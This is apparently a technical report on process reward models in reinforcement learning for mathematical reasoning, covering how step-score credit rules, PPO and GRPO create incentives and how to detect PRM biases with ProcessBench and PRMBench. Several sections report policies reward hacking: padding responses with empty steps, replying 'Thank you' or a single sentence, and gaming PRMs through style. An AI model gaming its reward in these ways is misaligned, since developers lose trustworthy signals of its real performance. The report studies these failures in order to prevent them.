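The value function doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the policy has finished its working and can either state the answer, earning 0.8, or restate a known fact first, earning 1.6 in total. If it does each half the time, the value function learns to predict 1.2, so answering at once has an advantage of −0.4 and restating has an advantage of +0.4. Once the policy always adds one restatement, the value function learns to predict 1.6, but adding a second restatement then earns more than that. Every step in this example is correct and the PRM may have scored them all accurately, so the incentive comes from summing the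 step scores.

Overcredit makes the problem worse because wrong steps can then add to the total too. Adding a constant to every score also matters under PPO, because a policy that writes more steps collects the constant more times. The summed step scores can also outweigh other rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and each step earns up to 1, two well-scored extra steps are worth more than getting the answer right.

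In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that most methods for training on PRM scores maximise the sum of the step scores, even though these scores are often highly biased.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and illustrate this with a response from one of their training runs. The problem is to rotate one complex number around another. The first three steps are "thinking", which prepares the work, and the other six are the solution. The last column is the sum of the scores from each step onwards, with γ = 1 and without the baseline or the KL penalty.

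| Step | PRM score | Summed return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The update makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to think without solving. The totals narrowly support this, since stopping after step 3 would have earned 2.71, compared with 2.54 for the full response. A solution with six well-scored steps would have earned far more than either, so stopping early earns more only when the policy can't write steps that the PRM scores well.

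The example may also show a fault that Cheng and colleagues did not intend. They treat the steps with negative scores as incorrect, but the arithmetic in the response appears to be right. Moving the centre of rotation to the origin gives √2 − 3√2i, rotating by 45 degrees gives 4 − 2i, and moving back gives 6 − 5i, the response's answer. If so, the PRM rejected correct steps, and summing the scores spread those false negatives over the solution while leaving the thinking steps with a net positive value.

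A baseline would change the signs too. If similar responses usually earned about 2.5, the first thinking step would have an advantage near zero. The example therefore shows how a sum can separate preparation from solution, but not how often it does. The experiments provide stronger evidence. Runs with summed scores collapsed early, while runs that used the lowest remaining score lasted much longer.

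### Step scores in GRPO

GRPO uses the group's average in place of a value function. In its ordinary form, with one reward per response, the advantage of every token in response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that uses PRM scores. It pools the scores of all steps in all the responses, subtracts the pool's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps. The paper reports that this version outperformed the outcome version on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

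A group of two responses is enough to see what can go wrong. The correct response has three steps, which the PRM scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The wrong one restates known facts five times, scoring 0.9 each time, and then makes an error that scores 0.5. The mean of the nine scores is 0.822 and their standard deviation is 0.147. After normalisation, a score of 0.9 becomes +0.53, 0.6 becomes −1.51 and 0.5 becomes −2.19. Summing from each step to the end gives the advantages:

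| Step | Correct response: score | Correct response: advantage | Wrong response: score | Wrong response: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.98 | 0.9 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −1.51 | 0.9 | −0.60 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.9 | −1.13 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.9 | −1.66 |
| 6 | – | – | 0.5 | −2.19 |

The opening of the wrong response gets +0.45 and the opening of the correct one gets −0.45, although the PRM scored both openings equally and scored the error lowest in the group. The first restatement is the only step that the update makes more likely.

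A little algebra explains the result. For the first step of a response with K steps,

opening advantage = K × (response's mean score − pooled mean) / pooled standard deviation

A response's first-step advantage is positive when its average step score is above the pooled average and negative when it is below, and having more steps makes the advantage larger in either direction. The wrong response averages 0.83 per step and the correct one 0.80. If the wrong response had three restatements instead of five, both would average 0.80 and their first-step advantages would be zero. With one restatement, the correct response would have a first-step advantage of +0.69 and the wrong one −0.69.

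The more the PRM overcredits the error, the less padding the wrong response needs to come out ahead. If the PRM had scored the error 0 instead of 0.5, the correct response's opening would have received +0.35 and the wrong one's −0.35. The wrong response would then have needed nine restatements instead of four. Padding can therefore put a wrong response ahead even when the PRM detects the error perfectly.

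Unlike a raw sum, the normalised sum does not favour every extra step, because a step that scores below the pooled mean counts against the response even if its raw score is positive. Cheng and colleagues had the opposite problem, a bias towards fewer steps. They transformed the scores so that a response's total stayed close to its lowest score, however many steps it had, and then subtracted the average step score of the other responses at every step. With a total of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.1 per step, a three-step response ends up with 0.3 and a six-step response with 0. Their policy learned to put everything into one very long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to check.

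Wu and colleagues object to pooling for a more general reason. They argue that scores from different positions in a solution are not alternatives to one another, so the mean of those scores is a poor estimate of what the policy could have scored at any one position. They therefore compare responses only at the same step. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains systems to operate software through its on-screen interface, still pools, standardising its process rewards over every step of every attempt in the group.

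### Which biases cancel within a group

Some PRM errors disappear when GRPO normalises the scores. If the PRM scores every step 0.1 too high, the pooled mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor has no effect either, because the standard deviation changes by that factor too. GRPO compares steps only within one question, so differences between questions also cancel, such as the higher scores that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels may give to easy problems.

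The base-rate shift from imbalanced training data only partly cancels, because it adds a constant to the log-odds rather than to the score. A shift of +1.0 shrinks the gap between a doubtful step at 0.50 and a good one at 0.90 from 0.40 to 0.23. Dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap again but does not restore the original spacing between all the scores.

Normalizing scores within a group doesn't remove a bias that varies between responses to the same question. If the PRM scores wordy steps higher, a wordy response gains relative to a terse one in the same group, and the update makes its wording more likely. Biases toward a particular tone, layout or order of steps have the same effect. Even an error that affects every response equally can remain if the responses have different numbers of steps. Suppose the PRM scores each first step 0.1 too high. Every response's total rises by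 0.1, but the pooled mean also rises, and it is subtracted once per step, so longer responses lose more. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage at the first step falls by 0.1 for a response with twice the average number of steps and rises by 0.05 for one with half the average.

The original GRPO loss has its own length effect because it averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 600-token response counts half as much as one in a 300-token response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this favours short responses among correct ones, since they get a stronger push per token, and long responses among wrong ones, since they get a weaker penalty per token. The paper finds the effect minor in GRPO, where the two tendencies roughly balance, and more serious in a variant that uses the probability of the whole sequence. A biased PRM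 could upset the balance in GRPO by giving wrong responses positive advantages more often, but the paper does not test that.

### How small differences become full-sized updates

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of an update depend on the relative spacing of the rewards within a group, not on their absolute differences. If three of four responses are wrong, a verifiable reward gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. If all four are wrong instead, and a PRM scores them 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92, with the extra 0.02 due to a more confident tone, the advantages are the same. The update then pushes the policy towards the confident tone as strongly as it would have pushed it towards the right answer.

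Adding a reward for the final answer helps only when some responses in the group are right. One method, which Liu and colleagues use as a baseline in *Save the Good Prefix*, rewards each response with a weighted mix of its average step score and its correctness. With equal weights, the correct response in the earlier group of two gets 0.90 and the wrong one 0.42, so the correct one scores higher despite the padding. If every response is wrong, the correctness term is zero for all of them. The responses' relative rewards then depend only on the PRM's step scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even small differences. This happens most on hard questions, where the policy rarely succeeds.

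Liu and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation in their own method because they found it could take extreme values once rewards were no longer just 0 or 1. Without the division, a difference of 0.02 produces an update proportional to 0.02. The bias still pushes the update in the same direction, but far less than a real difference in correctness does.

None of these algorithms checks whether a score is correct before using it to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* notes that existing methods rely fully on the reward signal, and that even the human labels in PRM800K may be wrong about 20% of the time. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a comment on the dataset's GitHub page.

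### Step rewards without a PRM

GRPO can produce step-level rewards without a PRM. Sullivan and Koller (2026) observe in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that responses in a group often begin with the same words. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but a shared opening receives the advantages of all the responses that contain it. The effect is the same as giving the opening its own reward, equal to the average outcome of those responses.

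This is close to a soft Monte Carlo label, with the policy generating its own completions. Sullivan and Koller prove that the two views give the same loss if the loss averages over all the tokens in the group and the policy is updated once per batch. The original loss averages within each response first, which would give shorter responses more weight in the shared opening's reward.

Like Monte Carlo labels, the implicit rewards therefore credit wrong steps that still lead to the right answer. If a biased reward model, rather than a rule, scores the responses, the shared opening receives the average of those biased scores.

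To see how often this matters, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and checked its groups of responses for shared openings. With six responses per question, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had one, and with 36 responses every group did. But two responses count as overlapping even if they share only their first word, so we can learn little from these figures about how much of the reasoning gets its own reward. The shared portion grew sharply as training went on and the responses became more alike.

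Sullivan and Koller also identify what they call a defect. In one of their examples, six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42, so the shared opening gets an advantage of −0.22, counted once for each of the three responses. The update therefore makes this opening less likely, even though the best response in the group starts with it.

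Whether this is a defect is debatable. The opening led to worse results on average, and an estimate based on samples should give more weight to what the policy does more often. Liu and colleagues describe the same arithmetic as a conflict between updates, in which correct responses promote the shared steps and wrong ones suppress them. They have evidence that the suppressed steps are often sound. Of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average.

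Sullivan and Koller's correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share the text up to and including that token. In the example, the opening still gets −0.22, but only once. This reduces the penalty on a common opening without reversing it, and likewise reduces the reward for a common good opening.

The first test of λ-GRPO was a small artificial task in which a model chose left or right four times. One path earned the highest reward, its close neighbours earned a negative reward, and all other paths earned 0.7. λ-GRPO found and kept the best path more often than GRPO in all six settings. At the end of training in the most extreme setting, the model trained with λ-GRPO chose the best path 75% of the time, while the model trained with GRPO never chose it. The task was built to trigger the problem, so the results show that the mechanism exists but not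 that it is common.

They then trained two small models on mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Model | KL weight | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | λ-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
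| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons on single benchmarks, and it reached a higher peak on held-out training problems in fewer than half as many steps. The largest gain, for the Qwen model without a KL term, comes partly from a GRPO run that left the model worse than before training. The Llama results are mixed, and its averages rest on very few solved problems. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, its only success in any run was a single problem. The Qwen scores on that set have a margin of about nine points either way. The results make λ-GRPO a promising adjustment for small models, but they do not show that the implicit step rewards can take the place of a good PRM, because Sullivan and Koller did not train a policy with one for comparison.

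## What happened when policies were trained on process rewards?

In several experiments, policies trained on PRM scores learned to write far too many steps, far too few, or no solution at all. The outcome depended on the PRM and on the rule that turned its scores into a reward.

### Needless steps under PPO

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues described an early case in detail. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on questions from the MathInstruct dataset. Their PRM started from the same model and was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step. During PPO training, the policy received 5 points for a correct final answer and the PRM score, between 0 and 1, for each step.

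The policy solved 24.9% of MATH problems before training and 30.6% after training on the answer reward alone. Adding the PRM's scores to that reward lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and accuracy fell further in later passes. Adding an outcome reward model's (ORM's) score instead made no difference.

The responses grew much longer, with many more steps. One response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence begins with the steps "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), but does none of these things. Its last steps are an emoji and single words, which the PRM scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The response's total reward was 146. A step can earn at most 1 point and a right answer earns 5, so the response must have had over 140 steps, and the points for a right answer hardly mattered.

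Some of these scores are defensible. An empty heading doesn't stop a completer from reaching the answer, so 0.98 may be an accurate forecast of success. The PRM also gave the emoji a low score. But when step scores are summed, even 0.20 adds to the total, so the policy gained reward from steps the PRM rated as poor. Gao and colleagues confirmed this without any training. When they added nonsense steps to the end of a correct solution, or repeated a step from the middle, the total reward rose far above that of the original solution.

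The KL penalty did not prevent the decline, although its weight of 0.1 was a hundred times the one Cheng and colleagues used. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

### Thinking without solving, one step, and no steps

In April 2025, Cheng and colleagues described three kinds of reward hacking. They trained three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Their main algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO but compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

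The first kind is thinking without solving, which they trace to summing the step scores. Two runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, after the policy had seen about 1,600 problems, even though one of them also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, both policies averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

The second kind of problem, a solution packed into one very long step, appeared after a rule based on the lowest step score replaced the sum. The baseline that penalised extra steps caused it, and a different baseline avoided it.

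In the third kind, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. In one run that used only PRM scores, this began at training step 270, and the PRM's reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The same thing happened in every other PRM-only run. Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's design, which scores each step without the later ones and so can't detect that nothing will follow "Thank you".

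Their scoring rule, which takes the minimum of the step rewards, probably contributed too. An extra step can lower a response's score but never raise it, so the rule encourages too few steps, and a single harmless line is the safest response. Summing the step rewards has the opposite problem of encouraging too many steps.

### Collapse within five updates

Cheng and colleagues also describe a much faster failure in a run that combined answer rewards with doubled PRM rewards. For 360 steps, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training remained stable. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses passed the answer check for the first time. Rewards and accuracy had collapsed by step 365, after about five policy updates at one per step.

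An answer checker scores only the final answer, so it gives full reward to a response that contains the right answer among pages of repetition. The PRM could in principle have penalised the repetition, but Cheng's team say its training data had no examples of such text.

Their explanation fits the timing, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Giving repetitive responses no answer reward helped little, and they report that the policy then learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition measure missed. That may be so, but the accepted responses could have caused the collapse or been an early sign of it. The doubled PRM rewards may also have contributed.

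### Training on PRM scores alone

In experiments published in March 2026, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, without an answer reward, on the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and the other used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

The summary's figures, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combine two quite different runs. With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

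The policy trained on the Qwen PRM ended up giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A response's score was the lowest score among its steps, so this one sentence, which contains no errors, was enough for a perfect reward. Cheng's policies had learned to do almost the same thing under a similar rule with a different PRM.

The policy trained on the Skywork PRM wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues took its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

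| Solutions | Skywork PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training added 0.395 to the score, and rewording removed 0.169 of it, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style.

The true share due to style could be somewhat lower, because rewording can itself lower scores a little. In their earlier test on ProcessBench, rewording lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. If the drop was the same here, the share would be about 38%. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have shown how large the drop was here.

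The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning either, because accuracy hardly moved. Much of it must come from something else that rewording doesn't change, perhaps the number of steps or the choice of method.

These runs used one small policy and 30 problems, almost none of which it could solve at the start. If a policy never writes a correct solution, no reward can make correct solutions more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's early reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, but only after about 10,000 updates.

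The flat accuracy in Tiwari's runs is therefore weak evidence about the PRMs' quality, much weaker than the rising reward, because a good PRM would have kept scoring wrong or empty responses low. A third run, with an answer reward on the same problems, would have shown how much accuracy could have improved.

### Runs in which process rewards helped

The same experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for training on a PRM. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks. Every run that used a PRM applied their lowest-score rule, and the runs in the last column also used answer rewards on a tenth of the problems.

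| Policy | Before training (%) | Answer reward only (%) | PRM only (%) | PRM and some answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as the answer reward, although it used no known answers to the training problems. The runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

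These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, and the PRM-only runs later collapsed. Because the PRM's reward was still rising, a developer without a set of problems with known answers would struggle to tell when to stop training.

The 53.3% average also depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. That policy scored 82.5% on it, while the policies in the two columns to its left each scored 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. Without AMC23, its average is 46.0%, against 45.3% for the answer reward alone. For the other two models, the combination still leads by more than three points without AMC23.

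Gao and colleagues got a small benefit from their PRM once they limited the reward for extra steps. The policy that had fallen to 11.2% reached 31.4% on MATH, compared with 30.6% when trained on the answer reward alone. A gap that small could be chance for a single model, but most of the six models they tested improved in the same way.

The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes PRIME, a method that keeps updating its PRM while the policy trains, using only whether final answers are right. In Cheng's comparison, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, and Cheng's own answer-only run from the same base model averaged 48.3%. The two training recipes differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the process rewards.

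*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) trains a reasoning model with a generative PRM and presents this as a more efficient way to learn mathematics. The step-level evaluation is unstable because the PRM wasn't trained for the task, and it requires several PRM calls. The method doesn't verify each step of wrong solutions, which the paper defends as a compromise because locating errors precisely requires a very capable PRM. It therefore avoids locating errors, the task PRMs are worst at.

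### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a PRM

Guo and colleagues list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, they write that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process.

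*DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* reports an unsuccessful attempt to use process reward models (PRMs). The PRMs were good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were limited compared with the extra computation. The paper adds that this failure doesn't rule out using PRMs to develop good reasoning models.

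This account is significant because the final model has 671 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest policies in the experiments above. But it gives no accuracy figures for the PRM runs and doesn't describe the PRM, so it's unclear whether a better PRM or a different credit rule would have changed the result. R1 does show that a PRM isn't necessary, since a version trained only by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards solved 77.9% of AIME 2024 problems.

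The developers were also wary of learned rewards in general, warning that a policy becomes more likely to exploit a reward model as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, they relied on human-written examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

### Is a PRM necessary?

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Is PRM Necessary?* that training on final answers may already teach a model to judge steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with an answer reward, using a variant of GRPO, and tested it repeatedly on ProcessBench. The model's ability to find the first wrong step improved along with its ability to solve problems, and often improved sooner.

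They also prompted large reasoning models to act as judges. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 of 83.5 on ProcessBench, and QwQ-32B, another model trained by reinforcement learning, had 83.7. The best dedicated PRM, with 72 billion parameters, had 78.3. But the reasoning models write a long analysis before judging, while that PRM only returns a number. Among smaller models, the dedicated PRM does better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 had an F1 of 53.0, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen PRM of the same size.

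The 72-billion-parameter PRM was of little use for choosing among the reasoning models' answers. Given 64 responses per problem, it tied with majority voting in all six comparisons (two models on three competitions). When the reasoning models ranked their own answers instead, they sometimes did better, but only by one or two problems per competition.

The reasoning models rated their own work too highly on hard problems. For one problem, QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions, of which 3 were right. When it judged these solutions itself, it accepted 55, including 53 of the 61 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 87% for whole responses. A policy trained on such judgements could exploit them as easily as it could exploit a PRM's scores.

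Feng and colleagues conclude that PRMs may not be essential for complex reasoning. Their experiments support this for models that have already learned from answer rewards, but none of the experiments trained a policy with a PRM, so they can't show whether one would have helped.

They also list Kimi 1.5, Open-Reasoner-Zero and QwQ-32B, along with DeepSeek-R1, as models that reached strong results without process supervision. So by mid-2025, several prominent reasoning models had been trained without PRMs. None of these studies covers the largest models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the developers of those models use process rewards.

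### Was it the PRM, the credit rule or the answer checker?

The clearest evidence of what caused the failures comes from runs that changed one component and kept the others. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest-score rule, training with the same PRM stayed stable for more than 200 steps instead of collapsing at step 25. When Gao and colleagues limited the reward from extra steps, accuracy recovered without any change to the PRM. Both results point to the credit rule as the main cause, although the PRM contributed by scoring empty steps highly. The credit rule also caused the one-step responses, through its baseline.

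The cause of the empty replies is harder to identify. Cheng's team blame the PRM's design, but they didn't test another design. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the different habits of their two policies to the two PRMs, but the runs also differed in their scoring rule, with one using the lowest step score and the other the last. Empty replies appeared with two different PRMs under much the same rule, which suggests that the rule was at least partly responsible.

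The elaborate but flawed solutions are the strongest evidence that a PRM was at fault. The Skywork PRM gave high scores to the last step of wrong solutions, and rewording the text alone removed a good part of the gain. The answer checker is implicated only in the five-update collapse, where the cause is least certain.

In most of these failures, the PRM rewarded text that contained no mathematical errors, such as "Understand pattern", "Thank you" or a promise to solve the problem step by step. A PRM's false-positive rate covers only incorrect steps, so even a PRM with a rate of zero could reward such text. To be a safe training signal, a reward also has to depend on whether the response makes progress towards solving the problem.

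## How can a bias be detected before a policy exploits it?

In the failed training runs, the PRMs' weaknesses became apparent only after the policies had learned to exploit them. Developers can look for such weaknesses earlier by running a PRM on solutions whose steps already have reliable labels, such as those in the public benchmarks ProcessBench and PRMBench.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. It comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, not the group that studied length bias. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. About half of the solutions have a wrong final answer.

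Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. The team discarded a solution unless three out of five experts agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including many with debatable errors. A PRM may therefore do worse on subtle mistakes than its ProcessBench score suggests.

The benchmark stops at the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution gets x = 2 where x should be 3, the next step may follow logically from the wrong value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that step is correct.

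The final score is the harmonic mean of two shares:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

E is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies exactly the right step, and C is the share of sound solutions in which it finds no error.

E depends on how often a PRM rejects correct steps as well as on its FPR. Suppose a PRM rejects 80% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones, and the first error is in step 5. The PRM identifies that step only if it accepts the four before it, so it succeeds 0.9⁴ × 0.8, or 52%, of the time, although its FPR is only 20%. A similar effect appeared with Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM on OlympiadBench, where lowering the threshold raised C from 31.9% to 48.1% and E from 17.9% to 18.9%. A lower threshold can't make a PRM reject more wrong steps, so E must have risen because the PRM stopped less often at correct steps before the first error.

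### Judging every step

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to test how well process reward models judge every step of a solution. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain one of eight kinds of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, with several for each problem. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels, with an average of 13.4 steps per solution, of which 2.1 are wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and approved just over 92% of the changes, so up to 8% of the test cases may be faulty.

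PRMBench counts some true but needless steps as errors, because two of its eight flaws are redundancy and circular reasoning. By the published counts, these two categories make up about 27% of the steps labelled wrong, so accepting such steps may account for part of the 69.3% FPR that Agrawal and colleagues report for the Qwen PRM. But even if that PRM accepted all of them, it would still have to accept about 58% of the other steps labelled wrong to reach 69.3%.

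### How one score can hide a high false-positive rate

PRMBench combines its results into a PRMScore:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1 for incorrect steps + w₂ × F1 for correct steps

Each F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of steps in that class that the model identifies and the share of its verdicts for that class that are right. Equal weights reproduce the published scores of the two models below. The F1 rows are calculated from the acceptance and rejection rates and the average number of wrong steps.

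| | ReasonEval-7B | ReasonEval-34B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps accepted (%) | 95.5 | 79.1 |
| Incorrect steps rejected (%) | 21.2 | 48.4 |
| FPR (%) | 78.8 | 51.6 |
| F1 for correct steps | 91 | 84 |
| F1 for incorrect steps | 29 | 37 |
| PRMScore | 60.0 | 60.5 |

About 157 of every 1,000 steps are wrong. The smaller model accepts 124 of these and rejects 38 correct steps, while the larger model accepts 81 wrong steps and rejects 176 correct ones. Their PRMScores are nearly the same because the larger model's extra rejections of correct steps offset its advantage on wrong steps. A developer who cares mostly about not accepting wrong steps would strongly prefer the larger model, but couldn't tell that from the PRMScore.

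ProcessBench's F1 can hide the same kind of difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both have an F1 of 46.7 on OlympiadBench, but Llama 3.3 accepts 94.1% of error-free solutions and locates 31.0% of errors, while Llama 3.1 accepts 69.9% and locates 35.1%.

The threshold for accepting a step can matter even more than the choice of model. Song and colleagues report a score of 65.1 for a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM in their main results, but 36.2 in their breakdown by class, where it accepts only 30.1% of correct steps. A different threshold could explain a gap that large.

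Comparing error rates across papers also requires checking what "positive" means. Song and colleagues use it for correct steps, while work on error detection usually uses it for detected errors. In that work, a correct step that the model wrongly flags is a "false positive", which this report calls a false negative.

### What recent models score

The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench and overall PRMScore on PRMBench. PRMBench's figure for o1-mini comes from a subset of 394 solutions.

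| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 |

Humans scored 83.8 on PRMBench. None of these models dates from 2026, but the Qwen PRM is still a strong baseline. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that the Qwen PRM had the best overall ProcessBench result in its comparison, although the paper's own method did better on the MATH problems.

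The Skywork and Qwen PRMs of the same size differ by 31 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.4 on PRMBench. This may be partly because ProcessBench uses mistakes that models made while solving problems, while PRMBench uses mistakes that GPT-4o inserted on request. On PRMBench's redundancy category, which is the closest to the empty headings that policies learned to write in training, the smaller Qwen PRM scores 49.0, barely above the score of about 46 that a model would get by accepting every step.

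Best-of-N measures something different from either benchmark. When Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to choose among eight responses, average accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, while the PRMs' PRMScores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. The rankings by these two measures were almost unrelated, with a Somers' D of −0.05 (1 would mean that they always agree on which of two PRMs is better, and −1 that they always disagree). A comparison of seven PRMs with such similar accuracies can't rule out a weak relationship, but a good Best-of-N result is clearly weak evidence of how a PRM treats wrong steps.

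### How many wrong steps does a test need?

An FPR measured on a sample has a margin of error, which depends on the number of incorrect steps in the sample and not on the total number of steps. For a measured rate p and n incorrect steps, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 incorrect steps and an FPR near 50%, the margin of error is 7 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes 800 incorrect steps. If one step in ten is wrong, a developer has to label 2,000 steps to get 200 incorrect ones. The true margin is usually wider, because steps from the same solution often share the feature that misleads the PRM and so aren't independent.

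Some published differences are smaller than this. ProcessBench has only 207 flawed GSM8K solutions. Zhang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter PRM locates the error in 72.0% of them and their 72-billion-parameter PRM in 78.7%. Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the difference could be due to chance. Comparing the two PRMs solution by solution would test the difference more precisely.

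### A new kind of policy can change the error rates

A PRM that does well on a benchmark may do badly on text from a policy that writes differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that models of different families and sizes write different kinds of steps for the same question.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and seven language models. At each step, a model wrote five candidates, and the system kept the one with the highest PRM score. Four of the models write ordinary mathematical solutions. The other three are reasoning models, which write a long, exploratory chain of thought before answering. The table gives accuracy without and with the PRM.

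| Model | OlympiadBench (%) | MATH500 (%) | MinervaMath (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36 | 66 → 69 | 24 → 25 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 25 | 40 → 55 | 11 → 16 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 22 | 43 → 52 | 10 → 15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 19 | 36 → 48 | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 42 | 54 → 49 | 15 → 14 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48 | 74 → 73 | 34 → 30 |
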